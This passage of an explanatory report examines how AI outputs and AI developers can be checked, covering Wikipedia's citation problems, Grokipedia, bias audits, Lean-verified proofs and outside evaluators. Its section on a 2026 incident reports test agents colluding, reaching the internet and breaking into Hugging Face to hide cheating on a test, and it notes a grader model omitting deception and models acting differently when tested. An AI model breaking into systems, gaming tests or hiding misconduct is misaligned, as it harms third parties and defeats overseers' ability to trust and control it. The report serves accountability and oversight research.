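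Some of the lost questions were probably repeats that nobody will miss. But when a programmer solves a new problem privately with a chatbot, others can't look up the solution or point out mistakes in it. Wikipedia is less exposed to this problem, though it faces some competition for contributors. The Wikimedia Foundation notes that AI companies now pay experts in fields such as medicine and law to train their models, while Wikipedia doesn't pay its editors.

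### How a false claim can acquire a citation

In July 2008, an American student named Dylan Breves added a joke to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. He wrote that people also called it the Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers and a university press book repeated the name, and the article eventually cited one of the newspapers as evidence for it. The claim was still there when *The New Yorker* told the story in 2014. An editor following the sourcing rule would have found a respectable newspaper that supported the sentence.

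AI could start the same process and then keep it going:

1. A chatbot invents a fact, and someone copies it onto a website without checking.
2. A Wikipedia editor takes the website for an independent source and cites it.
3. Developers collect both pages as training data, or their systems find them while searching.
4. A new chatbot states the fact and links to Wikipedia.

A user would then find a chatbot, a website and an encyclopedia in agreement, all because of one fabricated claim. The later sources would add no more support for it than blind followers add to a guru's claims in Goldman's example.

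No well-documented case seems to exist of one false claim completing the full loop between Wikipedia and AI systems, but there is evidence for parts of it. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic and other small languages had filled the Wikipedias in those languages with poor machine translations. Wikipedia may be one of the largest collections of text in such a language, so AI systems can learn the mistakes and produce worse translations, which other people then post. Few speakers are available to stop this, and Wikimedia decided to close the Greenlandic edition. English Wikipedia has far more editors, but its obscure pages may be almost as poorly monitored.

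### How the editors have responded

Wikipedia's editors had to deal with AI text early. Creston Brooks and colleagues estimated that more than 5 percent of the English articles created in August 2024 contained a substantial amount of AI-written text. A volunteer may need an hour to look up the sources of an article that takes a minute to produce with AI.

In August 2025, the editors of English Wikipedia adopted a rule to reduce that burden. Administrators can now delete an article immediately, without the week of discussion that deletion often takes, if it shows clear signs of being unreviewed AI output, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to books that don't exist. Reeves and colleagues report that in March 2026, after long and sometimes heated debate, the editors decided to block AI-generated content altogether.

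These rules make whoever posts the text responsible for having read it, which helps with answerability. They will be harder to enforce as AI improves. Volunteers can quickly discover that a cited book doesn't exist, but if the book is real and doesn't support the sentence, someone has to read the book to find out. Editors have also resisted AI from Wikipedia's host, the Wikimedia Foundation, which paused a trial of AI-written article summaries in June 2025 after they objected.

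AI companies have started to pay for some of the Wikipedia content they use. Observer reports that Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were among the companies that joined Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells fast, large-scale access to that content, in the year to January 2026. Google was already a customer. The money can make up for lost donations and pay for servers, which automated traffic puts under heavy strain. It doesn't directly replace a volunteer who would have noticed a wrong date, but the Foundation could spend some of it on recruiting editors and on better tools for patrollers. ClueBot NG has shown that such tools can save people a lot of work. They are weaker at catching subtle errors, because a program that recognises vandalism by its style has little evidence that a well-written sentence is false.

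### An encyclopedia that an AI system writes

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia with 885,279 articles. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered politically biased. xAI's model, Grok, writes and revises the articles. Readers can suggest corrections but can't make them.

At first, Grokipedia relied heavily on the work of the Wikipedia editors it was meant to replace. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 percent of the Grokipedia articles it examined carried Wikipedia's licence, and that these were on average 90 percent similar to the originals. The other articles were 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable. Across the site, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia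 cited neither.

Someone who shares Musk's view of Wikipedia could object that its editors' ratings are a biased way to judge sources. That objection has some force for newspapers, but very little for Stormfront. But the problem citations were a tiny share of the total, and a bad source can still be right about a particular fact. The study compared sources and text, so it doesn't show how many false statements each encyclopedia contains. According to *Epistemic Substitution*, later versions of Grokipedia appear to borrow less from Wikipedia.

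Grokipedia has human contributors, but they can't overrule Grok. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the people active on the same pages of both sites soon after Grokipedia began allowing suggestions, and found only a weak resemblance between the two groups. A Wikipedia reader with a good source can correct an article herself and defend the change in public, even against an administrator, while on Grokipedia she needs approval from a system owned by one company. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia in some answers, so its mistakes can reach people who have never heard of it.

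### What would show that the checking has weakened?

Most recent studies of Wikipedia count visits, edits or people, and Reeves and colleagues state that they didn't consider accuracy. These counts could fall while the checking stayed sound, for instance if the people who left had mostly made trivial edits. They could also hold steady while the checking got worse, especially if AI makes plausible falsehoods easier to write. Revert counts, like the software company's flat revert rate, leave out errors that nobody has found.

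| What researchers might find | What it would show about checking |
|---|---|
| Fewer page views | Little by itself, though errors on obscure pages may last longer |
| Editors undo fewer changes | Unclear, because there may be fewer bad changes to undo |
| Obvious vandalism stays up longer | Patrols or bots have weakened |
| Subtle false claims stay up longer | Fewer knowledgeable people are watching |
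| More citations don't support the sentences they follow | Editors are enforcing the sourcing rule less well |

The last two findings would be the most worrying, because subtle errors were already Wikipedia's weak point when it had more active editors. Magnus planted falsehoods, but researchers could study existing errors instead. Specialists could check the claims in a random sample of articles against the cited sources, and the public edit history would show how long each error had been there. Repeating this every year, with separate results for popular and obscure pages, would show whether the checking was getting worse, even if nobody knew exactly how many readers had left.

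## Are AI systems easier to check than human experts?

Researchers can send a chatbot the same question a thousand times in an afternoon, but to test doctors they have to recruit them, pay for their time and hope they answer as they would for a real patient. This difference may be the best reply to doubts about whether AI systems meet the conditions for trusting experts. If people can test a machine far more thoroughly than they could test a person, the tests might justify trust in AI the way colleagues, licences and reputations justify trust in doctors.

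Testers can change one detail of a question and ask an AI system again in a new session, so that the first version doesn't affect the second answer. They can also log every answer, while few doctors keep a full record of what they tell patients. The developer can read every number inside the system and alter some of them to observe the effect, which no neuroscientist can do with a surgeon's brain. A correction can reach every copy of the system at once, whereas thousands of doctors each have to learn and remember new evidence about a drug.

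### Finding discrimination

An employer who turns down a woman can say that another candidate interviewed better, and may sincerely believe it. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment meant to get around this problem. They answered more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, some with names more common among white Americans and others with names more common among Black Americans. The résumés with white-sounding names got 50 percent more replies. This was strong evidence of discrimination in the two cities, but each employer saw only a few of the résumés, so the experiment couldn't show which employers had discriminated or why.

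Mullainathan later helped to argue that algorithms make such questions easier to answer. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) set out the case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To prove discrimination, someone usually has to know why a decision went the way it did, and people's reasons are often unclear even to themselves.
2. Whoever builds a hiring algorithm has to settle things that a manager can leave vague, such as which outcome to predict, which facts about applicants to use and which past cases to learn from.
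3. If the law makes the builder keep records of these choices, investigators can examine each one.
4. Investigators can also give the algorithm the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the score changes.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers traced this to the algorithm's use of future medical spending, rather than illness, as the outcome to predict. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated them as needing less help. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from about 18 to 47 percent. A faulty assumption like this would be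 much harder to find in the judgement of several thousand doctors, and harder still to remove.

In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), Kleinberg and colleagues claim only that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect if the law imposes the right requirements. They concede that algorithms as currently used can increase the risk of discrimination. Their argument also suits a hiring algorithm better than a chatbot. When a tenant asks a chatbot about her lease, the developer never decided which outcome it should predict, so investigators have fewer explicit choices to examine. But they can still change one detail of the question and compare the answers.

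### An audit in numbers

Suppose an AI system reads descriptions of chest pain and advises patients whether to go to hospital. Testers want to know whether it treats men and women alike, so they give it 10,000 descriptions of men and 10,000 similar descriptions of women. It recommends hospital about half the time. The margin of error for the difference between the groups, at the usual 95 percent level, is

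1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of patients whom the system sends to hospital and n is the number of cases in each group. With p = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the testers would easily notice a gap of 3 points.

A panel of doctors might judge 50 cases per group, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points. If the panel sent 55 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women to hospital, the difference could easily be due to chance. To match the test of the AI system, the doctors would have to judge 20,000 cases, which would take about 1,670 hours at five minutes each.

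The testers can reduce the margin of error further by using the same 10,000 descriptions twice and changing only the patient's sex. If the advice changes in 4 percent of the pairs, the margin falls to about 0.4 percentage points. This would be hard with doctors, who might recognise a description they had already read.

Testing many cases can also give false confidence. Suppose the testers wrote each group's 10,000 descriptions by making 500 small variations on each of 20 originals, with different originals for the two groups. If the correlation between answers to variations on the same original is 0.1, each group provides only as much information as about 196 independent cases, and the margin is about 10 points.

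### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

People often object that nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reply in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that this holds machines to an unrealistically high standard, because human decisions are much less transparent than we suppose. A judge explains a sentence by citing the crime and the law, and nobody asks for an account of the judge's neurons. They think an algorithm should likewise give the kind of reasons that people give one another, without a description of its inner machinery. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in three steps:

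1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that they should be more transparent.
3. So the concern is a mistake.

Hill objects to the second step. He thinks AI systems worry people because they are opaque in a different way from humans, which can be true even if both are equally opaque. For example, we have long experience of how doctors go wrong when they are tired or out of date, and hospitals have rules to deal with it. Nobody had similar experience to warn them that a small coloured patch could make an image classifier label a picture as a toaster. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

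A British Psychological Society article describes work by psychologists who agree with Zerilli and colleagues. These psychologists argue that we only imagine we understand how other people decide, and that demanding more transparency from an algorithm could do harm if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. The article accepts this but adds that someone first has to show that the algorithm is more accurate.

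Zerilli and colleagues are right that opacity alone is no reason to prefer a person's judgement. But Boisseau's criticism of the analogy with experts suggests that a machine isn't worth believing just because it is no more opaque than a cardiologist. Kleinberg's argument also partly supports a double standard. If testing a system that advises millions of people costs a few hundred dollars, it seems fair to expect that test, even though nobody could expect the same of each doctor.

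### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the strongest example of AI work that is easy to check. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check it.

1. The author states the theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large public library of mathematics.
2. The author writes the proof as a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier results or from a few basic assumptions, called axioms.
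3. A program called the kernel compares every step with fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if a single step fails.
4. Anyone can download the proof, run the check again and list the axioms it uses, which would reveal any extra assumption.

If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, regardless of the author's competence, honesty or financial motives.

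On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, after running several checkers written in different programming languages. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). A faulty step could have survived only if all the checkers had missed it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had a lot to gain from the result, but this did not affect the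 checkers' verdict.

Some of this advantage comes from Lean rather than AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with them months earlier. If Masullo had written his proof in Lean, a computer could have checked it just as easily. People seldom write proofs in Lean because it takes so much work, but AI systems can now do much of that work.

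#### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Mathlib, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero. This convention is harmless to people who know about it, but someone who forgot it could prove a statement that looks impressive and means very little. Alpöge's proof avoided this danger because it used Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, and two comparison tools confirmed the match.

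In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described the result as part of another famous prize problem. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who released the Lean code and later the manuscript in November. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the problem, that form doesn't count unless the solver also proves further properties. If Woit is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the Lean code has no errors.

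A Lean proof may also fail to support the written paper that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product of the factors equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original proof was sound.

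Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. At one point, the paper claims a stronger bound than the Lean code proves. They don't claim the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But other mathematicians will want to reuse the paper's intermediate results, and the Lean code doesn't guarantee those.

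People also have to judge whether a result is new, because a proof checker only tests whether a proof is valid. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as "open", explained that the label meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

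#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. For the other results, readers had to judge the written argument themselves.

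OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts. The proof checker Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign if the formal proof followed the written one.

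Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. In late November, Infobae still reported that about 42 percent of the results had been formalised, though it may have been repeating the October figure. Most of the others apparently still await confirmation, and checking them is slow. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

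One prominent result, a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, has fared better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the release included this result and that people had edited the paper to make it readable. Within two weeks, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the proof. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis then confirmed the weaker statement, which follows from it.

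Lean also can't check what a company says about how it got its results. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised treating such claims as unverified until others can run the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem it fails on, much as readers of a journal that prints only positive results can't tell how many studies failed.

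### Looking inside the system

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside AI systems. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Part of the network seemed to represent Texas, and this led to the answer, Austin. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is better evidence than a doctor's account of her own reasoning, because the researchers could change the supposed cause and see the effect.

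But the team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even those explanations left out part of what the model was doing. Haiku was a small model and methods may have improved since, so the share could be higher now. The harder problem is that finding one cause of an answer doesn't rule out others, or show how the model will handle a different question. By comparing answers, researchers found that some models favour their own developers, but they still don't know what inside those models causes the bias.

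Even a complete explanation of how a model produced an answer wouldn't show that the answer was true. If a model had learned the wrong dose of a drug from a website, researchers might trace exactly how it recalled the number, and the process could look the same as for a correct dose. They would still have to consult a pharmacist or a reference book to find out that the number was wrong.

### Where the case weakens

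To run the chest-pain audit, people only had to know that similar men and women should get the same advice, not which patients needed hospital treatment. This made the audit easy to run, but a system that wrongly told half the men and half the women to stay at home would have passed.

Testers need the right answers to measure accuracy, and these usually come from experts. If experts check n answers and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 answers, they would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous advice. The system could produce these answers in minutes, but checking them at ten minutes each would take the experts 500 hours. Testers therefore still need independent experts, however quickly the system answers. Errors in the answer key can also make the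 results unreliable, as they did for several well-known benchmarks.

Tests of an AI system may also differ from how people use it. In a 2025 experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people in Britain considered invented medical cases. Three chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. Participants using the same chatbots named one in less than 35 percent, no better than people without a chatbot. Some left out important details, and others didn't follow a correct suggestion. These chatbots are now old, but testing a newer one without users would miss the same problem.

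Models may behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is an imperfect record of how it reached that answer. Developers also update their systems often, and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another, with both changes reaching every copy. Testers can at least rerun the old questions after each update, a check that no one makes when a doctor changes her habits. Outsiders often lack the access needed for more thorough tests, including any that examine the system's internals.

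Even a precise measure of average accuracy is weak evidence about whether a particular answer is correct, especially when the question is unusual. A Lean proof is valuable partly because it lets readers verify the particular result they care about, but most questions can't be checked in a comparable way.

| Question | What could check the answer | How well the case holds |
|---|---|---|
| Does this theorem follow from the axioms? | A proof checker | Very well, once people have confirmed what the theorem says |
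| Does this program produce the right output? | Running it on test cases | Well, for the situations that the tests cover |
| Does the system treat men and women alike? | Changing one detail in thousands of cases | Well, and better than for people |
| Does this scan show a tumour? | Past scans with later confirmed diagnoses | Fairly well, if the patient resembles those in the test |
| Can I take this remedy with my heart drug? | Reference works and pharmacists | Fairly well for common combinations, poorly for unusual patients |
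| Will this policy raise unemployment in ten years? | Events, much later and with many other causes | Badly, as for human experts |
| Should I leave my husband? | No agreed answer | Hardly at all |

### Checkable and checked

The affirmative case shows that people could check many AI answers more thoroughly than human ones. But the second of the five conditions requires someone who could find a mistake to look for one. People could have checked Surgisphere's data too, since any of the hospitals could have said whether it had supplied records, but for several weeks nobody asked. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release lacked a Lean proof, even though a tool for checking them existed and the company had one of the world's most capable AI systems to translate the proofs into Lean.

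The woman with the new heart drug is in a similar position. Testers could take 5,000 combinations of drugs and remedies from a pharmacists' reference work, ask a chatbot about each, and publish the error rate within days. They could separate the dangerous errors from the merely cautious ones, add kidney trouble to half the questions, and repeat the whole test after each update. No pharmacist could sit through such an examination. But she has no more reason to believe the chatbot just because such a test is possible.

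## Who checks AI developers from outside?

A test of a chatbot's drug advice would be worth more if someone other than the developer ran it and published the result. Several kinds of outsiders now examine AI systems. METR, an American nonprofit, studies whether advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm or escape human control. Apollo Research looks for systems that covertly work against their developers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. University groups, fact-checkers and journalists mostly study publicly available products.

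| Checkers | Who pays them | What they can examine | What they may publish | What follows when they find a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside a company | Donors, investors or clients | Unreleased models and internal records, within agreed limits | Their conclusions, often after the company has removed secrets | The company decides, under some public pressure |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | What it chooses, leaving out dangerous details | Advice to the developer and ministers, but no power to stop a release |
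| University groups and fact-checkers | Grants and donations, some from technology companies | Public versions of the systems | Anything | The developer may fix the fault or ignore it |
| Journalists | Readers, advertisers and donors | Public versions, documents and sources | Anything lawful | Publicity, and sometimes an official inquiry |

Any competent reader can criticise a scientific paper without asking its author, but the very few outsiders who see the most of an AI developer's work need the developer's permission.

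### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on computer-security problems. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. An OpenAI alarm went off on 19 July, staff connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, and the company admitted it on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to.

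OpenAI could have noticed the problem much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July didn't know how significant what the team had seen was.

OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how a test was scored so that they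 could hide their cheating. News reports had said the agents were trying to steal the answers, but they could already produce those.

The three had far more access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI controlled much of what they could examine and publish:

- OpenAI set the dates and questions. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were all out of scope.
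- The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the activity.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what the text notes.
- They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators also had too little time. They had six days on site, and each of them would have had to read more than 70 records a day to get through all of the roughly 1,300 very long records of what agents did and thought. They therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It missed data, reported differences between datasets that didn't exist, and in one case left out that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. The investigators reported these errors and expect they missed others. This is an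 example of the problem of one model grading another, and here the grader might have had a reason to be lenient.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that while editing they kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that such a report shouldn't be called independent, and wanted investigators with the powers of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. That seems too harsh on the findings, since the investigators published embarrassing details and stated the limits of their work. But the commenter is right about the arrangement, because an airline can't choose which week of a plane's history crash investigators may look at.

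OpenAI says it has since locked away the main model involved, isolated its tests more strictly and put much more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning. The outside investigators had no mandate to confirm any of this. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

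Evaluators make mistakes too. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen a key to an AI company's models from a researcher's personal cloud computer. METR noticed an unexplained jump in usage, cut off the researcher's access, told the company and tightened its rules. METR met part of the answerability condition by disclosing the theft, but the lapse shows why developers worry about giving outsiders access.

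### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also had to accept much of what the company told them without checking it. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, its confidence in the results depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

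In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings without editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised outsiders "employee-like access" too. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports.

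Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluation on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what Anthropic has written about biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

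Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

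OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

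In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms and adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the teams' members. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine has an interest in finding fault, but readers can check most of the article's points against Apollo's published terms.

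Mowshowitz thinks, fairly, that the programme is welcome but doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. The most valuable right Apollo's evaluators obtained is probably the right to describe what they couldn't see, because readers can then tell whether the evaluators found no problem or weren't allowed to look for one. By December both companies had evaluators in place or on the way, but Apollo's four months run into 2027, so there is little published work to judge yet.

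Rival developers could also check one another, since they have the skill and gain from finding a competitor's faults. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to an agreement. Such tests would be least useful for faults that both companies would rather not publicise.

### Laws and an accord

All of these arrangements depend on the companies' consent, but the European Commission can act without it. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No expert community has a regulator with quite these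 powers, although medical boards come close.

US state legislators have taken up outside auditing. Illinois' SB 315 concerns audits of the largest developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting private bodies approved by the state certify AI models. Certification would help a developer defend itself in court, which would give developers a reason to seek it, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed that auditors register with the state and that people be able to report their misconduct, much as patients can complain to a medical board.

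At national level, outside checks on AI developers rest only on a voluntary promise. In the White House accord of September 2026, the leading developers agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators, but РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* notes that the accord does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI presents its November programme as part of keeping this promise, so a company can apparently satisfy the accord on terms it sets itself. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

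### Auditors whom the audited company pays

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when a company chooses and pays its own judge. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the issuers pay for the grades. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

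That figure doesn't prove that the fees were to blame, since the agencies also failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. A 2012 paper by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie offers a cleaner test of whether fees affect ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, but S&P charged investors until 1974. In the years between, Moody's gave higher grades than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P also started charging issuers, its grades rose to match. The increase came in bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or were of lower quality, where the temptation to raise grades was greatest.

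METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem by refusing fees. But it can't evaluate a model without access, and the developer decides who gets access. Not being invited back could hurt METR's work as much as losing a fee would hurt a rating agency's profits, and the footnote about discouraging future invitations shows that its staff feel this pressure. Evaluators can also have closer ties to developers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The public could eventually judge rating agencies by which bonds had defaulted, but if an evaluator wrongly reports that a model is safe, nothing may happen for years to reveal the mistake.

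An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and chose the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors regularly recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings repeated. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI developers could likewise pay into a fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators. Random choice would be harder because so few groups are qualified, but a company could at least no longer drop an evaluator for criticizing it.

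### Dangerous systems and ordinary answers

Inside the companies, Apollo is looking for subversion, METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed, and SecureBio is examining weapons risks. These evaluators aren't checking whether a chatbot is right about tenancy law. The priority makes sense, because a system that attacks other companies' computers could do more damage than one that gets a notice period wrong. But a model could pass all of these assessments and still give bad advice about a herbal remedy, so users can learn very little about a model's answers from a headline announcing that independent experts have examined it.

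The European rules have a similar gap. They require developers of general-purpose models to document their work, respect copyright and, for the most powerful models, manage severe risks, but they don't set a standard for how often a chatbot's answers must be right.

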